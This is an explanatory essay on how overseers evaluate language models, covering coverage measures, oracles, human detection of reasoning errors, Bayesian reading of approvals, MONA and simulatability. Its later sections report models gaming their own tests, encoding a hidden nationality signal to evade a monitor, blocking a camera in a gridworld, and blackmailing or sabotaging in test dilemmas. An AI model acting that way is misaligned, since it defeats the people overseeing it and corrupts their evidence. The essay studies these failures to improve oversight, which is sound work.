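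The choice of facts to list matters at least as much as the size of the combinations. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage figures can mislead if the list omits important features or includes unimportant ones. If the refund overseer listed only the receipt and the flag, pair coverage would be 100%. If the overseer added an irrelevant fifth fact, such as whether the request arrived on a weekend, and had reviewed only weekday requests, pair coverage would fall from 54% to 48%.

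Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find out which features matter. For each combination of features, researchers train a new model on data without that combination, then compare the model's performance on test cases that contain the combination and test cases that don't. In one set of satellite images of aircraft, the hour of the day affected both precision and recall, while the season affected only recall. Training a large language model from scratch for every combination would be far too expensive. Changing a fact in an approved case and running the model again is much cheaper, but someone still has to think of which fact to change.

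Combinatorial coverage can also compare two settings. Lanus and Freeman report that an aircraft classifier trained on images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, while one trained on the north did equally well in the south. The northern images covered more of the southern feature pairs than the southern images covered of the northern ones. This comparison concerns the data a model learned from, not the cases a reviewer had checked, but an overseer could compare approved cases with real requests in the same way. For the refund agent, the overseer would get a list of pairs that appear in customers' requests but that nobody has reviewed.

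### Covering the steps of reasoning

Step coverage is the share of reasoning steps that an overseer has judged. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, works out mathematically what a learner can infer from judgments of every step, every *k*th step, or only the final result. In all three cases, the learner can read the whole chain of reasoning and lacks only the verdicts on any unjudged steps.

With a verdict only on the result, the learner has to work backwards. Suppose the learner wants to know whether step *t* of an *H*-step process is sound or faulty. The two possibilities lead to different chances of success at the end, but every later step blurs the difference, since a later step may repair an error or spoil good work. Emadi measures the difference with a statistic called χ²-divergence, which is larger when two probability distributions are easier to tell apart. Let Δ² be its value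 just after step *t*, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction η of it. At most η^(H−t)Δ² is left at the end. To tell the two possibilities apart with a total error rate of at most ε, the learner then needs at least

(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t)Δ²)

final results, provided that η^(H−t)Δ² is no more than 1. The number grows exponentially with the distance between the step and the end.

Rearranging the formula gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which *n* final results can still be informative about a step. It is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η). With 10,000 results, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the horizon is about 47 steps, so the results can't be informative about the earliest steps of a 50-step process. If η is 0.9, the horizon is 72 steps and the results may be informative about all 50. Running the same problem many times gives less information than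 the number of runs suggests, because the runs tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between runs is 0.1, any number of them gives at most as much information as ten independent runs.

Judging every step avoids the problem, because the learner gets direct evidence about each one, but it requires the most verdicts. Judging every *k*th step is a compromise. The signal about a step is then blurred only until the next verdict, so the hardest step to evaluate is the one furthest from its next verdict. Emadi proves that even spacing is best for this worst case if all steps blur the signal equally. If some steps blur it more than others, the verdicts should be closer together around those steps.

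Two reviews that judge the same number of steps can therefore differ in value. Suppose an overseer judges steps 4 and 8 of a 12-step solution and the final result. No step is then more than three steps from the next verdict. If the overseer judges steps 10 and 11 instead of 4 and 8, step 1 is nine steps from the next verdict. With η = 0.85, Emadi's bound on the number of solutions needed to evaluate step 1 is then about 2.7 times as high as in the first review.

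High approval rates for individual steps can also be misleading, because a single bad step makes a proof invalid. In Emadi's example, each step of a 100-step process is right 99% of the time. On average 99 of the steps are right, but the probability that all of them are is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

Emadi's formulas assume that what happens next depends only on the current state of the reasoning, under some suitable description of that state. A richer description makes the assumption easier to satisfy but can also change η, so η has to be estimated for a particular system before the formulas give usable numbers. The results are also about tracing failures to steps, given many solutions, not predicting the next solution. Step coverage includes only the steps the model wrote down. The refund overseer read every step of four explanations, none of which included the clause about amount and referral.

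### Covering neurons

Neuron coverage doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. It is the share of a neural network's neurons whose activation (the number a neuron computes for each input) exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in 2017 with DeepXplore, a system for testing neural networks, and others soon proposed finer versions. Critics found that some of these measures correlated little with the quality of the model. Most of this work was on networks that process images.

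Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried the measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They began with 5,000 ordinary inputs that the model classified correctly. These inputs activated 100% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5. They then used known attack methods to change the wording slightly, for example by misspelling a word, and obtained 5,000 altered inputs that the model got wrong. So a model can pass every test in a set that activates all its neurons and still fail on thousands of slightly altered inputs.

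A stricter threshold leaves more room for coverage to increase, but the increase has little to do with errors. Ren and colleagues compared altered inputs that changed the model's answer with similarly altered inputs that didn't. Both kinds raised coverage, but those that caused errors raised it by only 0.32% more. Most of the increase came from adding new text of any kind. The coverage measures were better at detecting variety, and they ranked sets of inputs in the expected order of diversity in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks.

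Coverage can also guide a search for failures. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. In the guided searches, they kept variants that raised coverage and altered them further. They then counted the adversarial inputs, meaning variants with much the same meaning that nevertheless changed the model's answer:

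| Search method | Adversarial inputs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes, no guidance | 1,589 |
| Guided by neurons above a threshold | 1,604 |
| Guided by neurons outside their range in training | 1,815 |
| Guided by neurons above their maximum in training | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Basic neuron coverage found 15 more adversarial inputs than random changes did, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined method found 456 more, or 29%, so the measures seem to contain some information about where failures are. That may be reason enough to use them for someone who is looking for failures and has computing time to spare.

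However, a better search method doesn't make high coverage a good reason to stop searching. The experiment counted only the failures each method found, so it provides no estimate of how many remain. It also didn't determine how many separate faults the 2,045 adversarial inputs exposed, and a few weaknesses might account for all of them. An overseer would need both numbers to decide whether a review was adequate.

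### Whether coverage predicts the detection of faults

The case for coverage as an adequacy measure would be stronger if test sets with higher coverage reliably caught more faults. Researchers have studied this in code testing for decades. In one early experiment that Zhu and colleagues describe, Frankl and Weiss generated many test sets for nine small programs and measured coverage with a criterion that requires tests to follow each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. The chance of exposing an error clearly depended on coverage only when coverage was above about 97%. If other criteria behave like that, the difference between 54% and 80% may mean very little.

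Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied tests for large Java programs and found that larger test sets had higher coverage and caught more planted flaws. When they compared test sets of equal size, coverage was much less correlated with the number of flaws caught. This suggests that coverage had mostly reflected the number of tests.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the study with tests written by language models, and used real bugs as well as planted ones. The researchers had 11 models in 13 settings write 101,123 tests for both the buggy and repaired versions of 318 Java methods. A set of tests caught a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one.

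Branch coverage helped identify which models wrote better tests, but it was a poor guide to which of one model's test sets were better. With each of the 13 settings as one data point, and tests written from repaired code, average branch coverage had a correlation of 0.861 with the share of bugs caught. The correlation was 0.858 when every test set had ten tests, so size didn't explain this correlation. The mutation score, based on planted flaws, had a similar correlation of 0.863. But among test sets by the same model, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was typically below 0.2.

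Even the correlation between models was weak when the models had written their tests from the buggy code. In one example, a method should have compared only the contents of two pieces of text, but its buggy version also required them to be of the same type. When a model saw the repaired version, it wrote a test that expected "abc" to equal "abc" stored as another type, but when it saw the buggy version, it wrote one that expected them to be unequal. The second test exercises the faulty code and passes. An overseer who takes the list of conditions from a model's explanation runs a similar risk, because if the explanation gets the rule wrong, that mistake determines what the review checks.

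*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examined faults in code that models had written. Five models produced 233,300 solutions to Python programming tasks, and 73,785 of these behaved differently from a reference solution. The researchers discarded faults that were easy to trigger and kept the one that was hardest to trigger for each task and model, which left 6,066. Each of these produced a wrong result on at most a quarter of the available tests. The refund agent's fault is within that limit, since it causes a failure in 3 of 16 cases.

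For each fault, Hamidi and colleagues drew model-written tests at random and kept those that raised coverage, until the selection had the same coverage as the whole pool. They did this 100 times for each criterion. On average, selections based on statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those based on branch coverage 38.9%, and those based on planted flaws 32.2%. So even test sets that matched the pool's full coverage missed most of these faults. The sample was deliberately limited to hard faults, and the percentages would be higher for ordinary ones.

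The team also asked which criterion finds faults soonest if a person has to check each test. They called all three a weak prioritization signal, with little improvement over picking tests at random. On one of the four sets of tasks, they found no difference from random selection. So, at least for code, an overseer with time to read twenty cases has little reason to expect a coverage measure to pick the most revealing twenty.

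Both 2026 studies are about tests that run code, so applying them to approvals of reasoning is an analogy, but one of Hamidi and colleagues' results is especially relevant to an overseer. The selected tests made about a third of the faulty programs produce a wrong result, but they detected only about 1–2% of the faults. In the other cases where a program produced a wrong result, the error was visible, but the test still passed because it had the wrong expectation or none that applied.

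## The overseer as the judge of correctness

A review needs revealing cases, and it also needs someone or something to judge each case correctly. The tests in Hamidi and colleagues' experiment rarely did so.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling a system's correct behavior on a given input from behavior that may be incorrect. Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) had already described a severe form of the problem, in which a program is non-testable if it has no oracle or if working out the right output would take the tester an extraordinary amount of time. Many such programs were written to find answers people didn't already have.

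Testers get around the problem where they can by using a formal specification or an earlier version of the program as an oracle, or by looking for obvious failures such as crashes. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with. Of these, 317 dealt with specifications, 245 with oracles derived from other material, and 76 with obvious failures. Only 56 were about what to do when no automated oracle is available.

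In that situation a person has to check the results. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information, since a person may know informal requirements, norms and domain facts that nobody has written down. The overseer of a language model is usually in this position. If the shop had a procedure that judged every refund decision correctly, it could use that procedure to make the decisions and wouldn't need the agent.

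### Sound and complete overseers

An oracle can go wrong in two directions, and Staats and colleagues define a property that rules out each:

- An oracle is **sound** if everything it passes is correct: *o(t, p)* implies *corr_t(t, p, s)*.
- An oracle is **complete** if it passes everything that is correct: *corr_t(t, p, s)* implies *o(t, p)*.

Neither completeness nor soundness is worth much alone, since an overseer can be complete by approving everything or sound by rejecting everything. Staats and colleagues give the example of an incomplete oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects a program's answer of 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the purpose. Such rejections waste testers' time, but an unsound oracle does more damage because people rely on its passes. Staats and colleagues point out that passing a test shows the program works on that test only if the oracle is sound,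 and that in practice oracles rarely are. Testers often assume the program works on those tests anyway.

If the refund overseer wrongly believes that the shop wants to pay any large request that staff have referred, they would approve all sixteen cases, including the three in which the agent is wrong. The review would cover the entire decision space and still leave the fault in place. A more cautious overseer who objects to every refund over the limit would approve eleven cases, all correct, and reject five, two of which were also correct. That overseer is sound but incomplete, and the shop would have to investigate five cases, two of them false alarms, to find the three real failures.

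### What the overseer can see

Staats and colleagues use the term oracle data for the part of a program's state that the oracle takes into account. Some oracles see only outputs, while others also see internal values. A small program shows how much this can matter:

```
out = 0
temp = 0
repeat forever:
    out = temp
    temp = input × 2
```

At each step, *out* should equal the input from the step before, or 0 at the first step. The last line is wrong because it doubles the input. The input can be any of the 100 whole numbers from −49 to 50.

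A tester could run all 100 one-step tests. In each, *out* is 0, as it should be, so an oracle that checks only outputs never detects the fault. An oracle that also checks *temp* detects the wrong value for every input except 0. The tester could instead run a single two-step test with random inputs. The doubled value reaches the output at the second step, and the output is wrong unless the first input was 0, which has a probability of 1 in 100. An oracle that also checks *temp* misses the fault only if both inputs were 0, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

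| Probability of detecting the fault | Judge sees outputs only | Judge also sees internal values |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-step test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Whether the single longer test is better than the hundred short ones depends on what the judge can see. A judge who sees only outputs should prefer the longer test, but one who can see inside the model should prefer the short ones.

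If the fault is one line up instead, the program stores the input correctly in *temp* but doubles it when copying it to *out*. The program behaves exactly as before for a user, but *temp* is always right, so a judge who sees it learns nothing extra. The one-step tests never detect the fault and the two-step test detects it with probability 0.99, whichever judge reads the results.

The same considerations determine when reading a model's reasoning is better than reading its answers. The fault has to affect the reasoning while leaving the answer correct. In the refund example, this could happen when a customer with a receipt and a clean account makes a large request that staff have referred, and the agent rightly pays. If the agent explains that staff referred the request, an overseer who knows the policy can spot the faulty clause even though the decision is correct. If it cites the receipt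 and the clean account, as it did in the four approved cases, its explanation adds nothing to its answer. Reading the reasoning also helps less when the overseer can follow a case until its consequences are visible, just as seeing *temp* only raised the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 in the longer test.

According to Staats and colleagues, an oracle with more information always detects faults at least as well as one with less, provided that both are complete. Their claim is about oracles that compare values with expected values. It needs evidence before it is applied to human overseers, because a person who reads an argument for a wrong answer may accept that answer when they would otherwise have rejected it.

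### How well people find errors in reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, to find errors in reasoning by GPT-5. The problems involved arithmetic, factual questions or logic, and the solutions averaged about four steps. The researchers put exactly one error, a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions and left the others correct. Each participant judged the same problem in six formats:

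| Format of the reasoning | Located the error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One of several sampled chains, chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

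The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. An organization that let its overseers choose how to read a model's reasoning could therefore end up with less reliable approvals. The sample is small, though, with at most 50 judgments per format, split between flawed and correct solutions. The task was also easier than most real oversight, because the solutions were short and the form included a question about where the error was.

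People do worse when the subject has no clear right answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. The researchers had altered the rest by leaving out an important premise or step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. They reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contained a contradiction and 66.3% where it contained an invented detail, but only 39.4% where it had an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Omissions were the most common kind of error the researchers found in the unaltered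 reasoning of six models, and models acting as judges were bad at noticing them too.

Participants who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning. Park and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scrutiny, but the correlation was modest (−0.29), and finding an error could also have made people disagree. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. When the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", participants noticed fewer errors, while their agreement and trust hardly changed.

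Adding more overseers does not necessarily make the verdict more reliable. Barr and colleagues allow for an oracle that is right only with some probability, and note that repeated verdicts can give any desired level of confidence if each is right noticeably more than half the time. Overseers do not meet that condition for omissions. If readers independently noticed an omission 39.4% of the time, a majority of 101 readers would notice it less than 2% of the time. If any one of ten readers could reject the reasoning, the group would catch 99% of omissions but also reject about 81% of sound chains.

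### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers by the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The study randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

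| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by about seven, but each figure comes from roughly a hundred judgments,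 so either difference could be due to chance. It is more worrying that participants approved 54% of the wrong answers even when they could see the model's full reasoning.

The participants' impressions of the reasoning were no guide to whether an answer was correct either. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong. They judged answers accurately 55.8% of the time when they found the reasoning helpful and 66.7% of the time when they did not.

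Results from other experiments differ on how much explanations help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation, while people given explanations written by experts scored 55.5%. Even with the model's explanations, they corrected only 47.5% of its wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely on a model's predictions more without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling which ones to follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes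 the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the answer. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to check an argument about it, while a physics solution is hard to check without knowing physics. But people can be persuaded even on familiar subjects. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to commonsense questions were, and found that arguments written by a model shifted those ratings. The arguments also shifted the ratings of models acting as judges.

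Showing both sides of a question is the most promising change to the format so far, though the evidence for it is limited. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who consulted a language model before judging. Participants who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis. The study also found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone, which is discouraging for an overseer who has to catch the model's mistakes.

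### Checks that need no right answer

When nobody knows the right answer, testers often use a partial oracle, a check that can settle only some questions about correctness. The standard kind uses metamorphic relations, known relationships between the right results for different inputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 still knows it must equal the sine of π − 1.2. If a program's results for these two inputs differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

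Under the shop's policy, two refund requests with the same receipt and flag status should get the same decision, which gives us a metamorphic relation for testing the agent. In three of the eight pairs of requests that differ only in amount, the agent makes different decisions for the two requests. A computer can detect these inconsistencies without using the correct decisions or any explanations, so it can also check cases that no overseer has time to review.

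A relation like this is complete, since a correct agent always satisfies it, but it isn't sound, because an agent that refuses every request also satisfies it. The relation also has to come from someone who knows the policy. The overseer who thinks large, referred requests deserve a refund would never have written it.

### How much an approval should change anyone's mind

Even an unsound overseer's approval is evidence, as long as a flawed model is less likely to get it than a sound one. Suppose a share *f* of models are flawed, a flawed model passes the review with probability *a*, and a sound model passes with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which passed is flawed is

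*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

Suppose 10% of models are flawed and the overseer approves every sound model. If the overseer also approves half of the flawed models, approval lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 5%. If the overseer approves nearly all of the flawed models, the probability stays near 10%.

Suppose 10% of refund agents have the faulty clause about amount and referral, the rest are correct, and the overseer judges every decision correctly. An agent with the clause always passes the review of four small, unreferred requests, so *a* is 1 and approval leaves the probability of the fault at 10%. For a review of one randomly chosen request for each combination of receipt and flag, *a* is 108/256, and approval lowers the probability of the fault to about 4.5%.

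The rule also shows how much human error weakens approval as evidence. If 10% of reasoning chains had an omission and the rest were sound, a reader as accurate as Park and colleagues' participants would approve 60.6% of the flawed chains and 84.5% of the sound ones, so an approved chain would still have a 7.4% chance of containing an omission. If the flaws were contradictions instead, the chance would be 3.9%.

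All these figures assume that nobody has trained the model to pass. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post from March 2025, gives an example in which 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developers run the test only after training, discard any model that fails and start again, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalize failure during training, and misaligned models need only a small change to pass, the post estimates that the chance stays at about 10%, because training would mostly make misaligned models pass the test without making them aligned.

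The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgment about how training works, as the post acknowledges. Training might remove the flaw instead of hiding it. In reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, and that some are better used in training and others held in reserve. Holding a test in reserve doesn't fully protect it either, since developers who use its results to decide what to try next can gradually fit their models to it. Nor does it make a weak test stronger. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

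### Rewarding only plans that make sense to the overseer

If approval has to be part of training, developers can at least limit how an agent exploits it. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behavior the designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step ones, such as disabling a check now to benefit later. An overseer may see nothing wrong with any of the steps in a longer plan. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to remove the incentive for such plans without requiring the overseer to recognize them.

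In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA leaves out the later rewards and maximizes

*r^I(s, a)* + *r^A(s, a)*,

where *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training no longer reinforces an action because of what it made possible afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step in advance. The overseer can still be wrong about a step, and the agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good.

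Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming task, then code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and bad code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it scored low on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The overseer's verdicts on the tests were the same in both cases, but only ordinary training rewarded the model for writing tests that would be easy to pass later.

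In another environment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone. It summarized a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances more doubtfully. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The researchers revealed the signaling by changing only the nationality on the applications, much as a tester would check a metamorphic relation. The change greatly reduced the performance of the model with ordinary training but did not affect that of the model trained with MONA.

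In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model gained by mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden signal. This suggests that the monitor had not taught the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The last environment was a small grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

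MONA depends on withholding an action's results from the overseer, although seeing them would normally make the overseer a better judge. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden signal returned. Training was again rewarding whatever led to a good result, whether or not the overseer could see why. They accept that MONA would make a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts at first took for a blunder, hard to learn. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that stores the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, but think that much more capable ones might need it.

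In the grid experiments, the approval came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could provide. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with learned approval from two classifiers that predicted whether an action belonged to intended behavior or to hacking. Heath compared the results with the original project's released data, in which agents given ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained using MONA with exact approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In the best run with learned approval, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs were mostly single trials of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they do not show whether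 learned approval is safe once an agent becomes competent.

### Better test results without better behavior

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to train a model on cases that resemble a test. The test used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept only responses in which a judge model found that the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these responses lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then prompted the model to discuss the ethics of the situation in its responses, and training on those lowered the rate to about 3%. The judge had approved the decision in both sets of responses, so the difference came from the reasons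 given for it.

But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. In Bayes' rule, this training raises the probability that a flawed model passes the test.

Examples less like the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the model had no temptation to resist. About 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this advice improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the resulting model did better in the audits. So training on approved reasoning can improve behavior in unfamiliar cases, but the test results alone wouldn't have shown which training had done so. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios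 like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

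## Whether an approved explanation predicts other cases

An overseer can test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do in another case, and then running that case. If the refund agent says it refused a small request because there was no receipt, the overseer can predict that it will also refuse a large request without a receipt. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which a reader of a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to changed versions of the input. The answers don't have to be right, so an agent that said it favored customers with short names would do well on this test if it did favor them.

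### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, split the idea into two measures. Suppose a model *M* answers a question and explains its answer. A reader of the explanation then looks at a changed question *x′* and predicts an answer *h(x′)*, or declines to predict if the explanation doesn't settle the matter. Let *K* be the set of changed questions for which the reader makes a prediction. **Simulation precision** is the share of these predictions that are correct:

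precision = (number of *x′* in *K* for which *h(x′)* = *M(x′)*) / |*K*|.

**Simulation generality** is one minus the average similarity between two different questions in *K*:

generality = 1 − (sum of α(*x′*, *x″*) over all ordered pairs) / (|*K*|(|*K*| − 1)).

Here α is a similarity score, such as the share of words that two questions have in common. An explanation that determines the answers only to near-copies of one question has a generality close to 0.

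In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly isn't. The explanation was factually correct and coherent, but it led to a wrong prediction of GPT-4's other answer.

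Generality measures the variety of cases that an explanation seems to account for, whatever the model does in them. It resembles coverage, except that the cases it counts are ones a reader feels able to predict without running them. An explanation acts as a uniformity hypothesis, and precision measures how often that hypothesis holds, which shows how much of the apparent coverage is real.

The refund agent's overseer approved the rule that the agent pays when there is a receipt and no flag. That rule correctly predicts the agent's decision in 9 of the 12 unread cases, a precision of 75%. The measured precision would depend on which cases the overseer ran. If the overseer ran only requests that differ from an approved one in amount alone or in referral alone, they would all match the rule, and the measured precision would be 100%.

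Shorter explanations tend to have higher generality. If α is the share of the four facts that two requests have in common, "no receipt and no flag, so no refund" leads to predictions for three unread cases and has a generality of 0.33. "No receipt, so no refund" leads to predictions for six and has a generality of 0.42. Precision is 67% for both, so the shorter explanation produces two wrong predictions instead of one.

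### Plausible explanations that predict badly

Chen and colleagues used these measures to evaluate free-text explanations, and they describe their evaluation as the first of its kind. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, and Stanford Human Preference asks which of two replies people preferred. Language models wrote the changed questions, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for Stanford Human Preference.

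Online workers who had passed a qualification test made the predictions for StrategyQA, with three workers per changed question. They judged whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and could use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. About 59% of the changed questions were predictable in this sense. GPT-4 made the predictions for the preference task because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, though both levels of agreement were fairly weak.

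| Simulation precision | GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | GPT-3.5, explanation after it | GPT-4, reasoning before the answer | GPT-4, explanation after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Human preference | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Chen and colleagues had expected the chain of thought to be more precise because the model writes it before its answer, but they found no clear difference.

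To check that precision could detect bad explanations, the researchers took questions a model normally answered correctly and made it argue for the other answer. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations and 83.4% for normal ones.

People rated the plausibility of each explanation by judging its factual correctness and coherence, much as an overseer does when approving one. Chen and colleagues compared the four explanations of each question and found an average correlation of 0.012 between plausibility and precision. Two people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.388, so disagreement among the raters can't explain a result so near zero. An overseer who picked the most convincing of the four explanations would have learned almost nothing about which one best predicted its model's other answers. Rewarding models for explanations that people like may therefore not make them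 more predictive.

Plausibility may still be useful. Each correlation was based on only four explanations, all from fairly capable models, and an overseer might well have rejected the forced explanations. The models are also from 2023, and both tasks offered only two answers. Generality had almost no correlation with precision either, so an explanation that settles a wide variety of cases isn't necessarily more or less reliable about them.

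The results also depend on who writes the changed questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticize a changed question that asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The model had originally compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. Its explanation didn't mention dollar bills, so a reader would have to know what the model believes about them to predict its answer.

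Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. If people could already predict 80% of them, a precision of 80% would mean the explanation added nothing.

### What the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues included that comparison. If *a₀* is a reader's accuracy without the explanation and *a₁* is the accuracy with it, their normalized simulatability gain is

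(*a₁* − *a₀*) / (1 − *a₀*).

A value of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it misled readers.

In the refund example, the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose a reader knows only that the agent paid one small, unreferred request, and guesses that it will pay all twelve unread ones. The agent pays six of them, so *a₀* is 50%. Learning the agent's stated rule raises accuracy to 75%, for a normalized gain of 0.5. But suppose the reader has seen all four approved decisions, and predicts that requests with the same receipt and flag status will get the same decision. That reader is right 75% of the time without any explanation, so the gain is 0.

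Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. For the changed input, they used another record from the same dataset that generally differed in at most two features. This kept the changes realistic. Five other language models served as readers.

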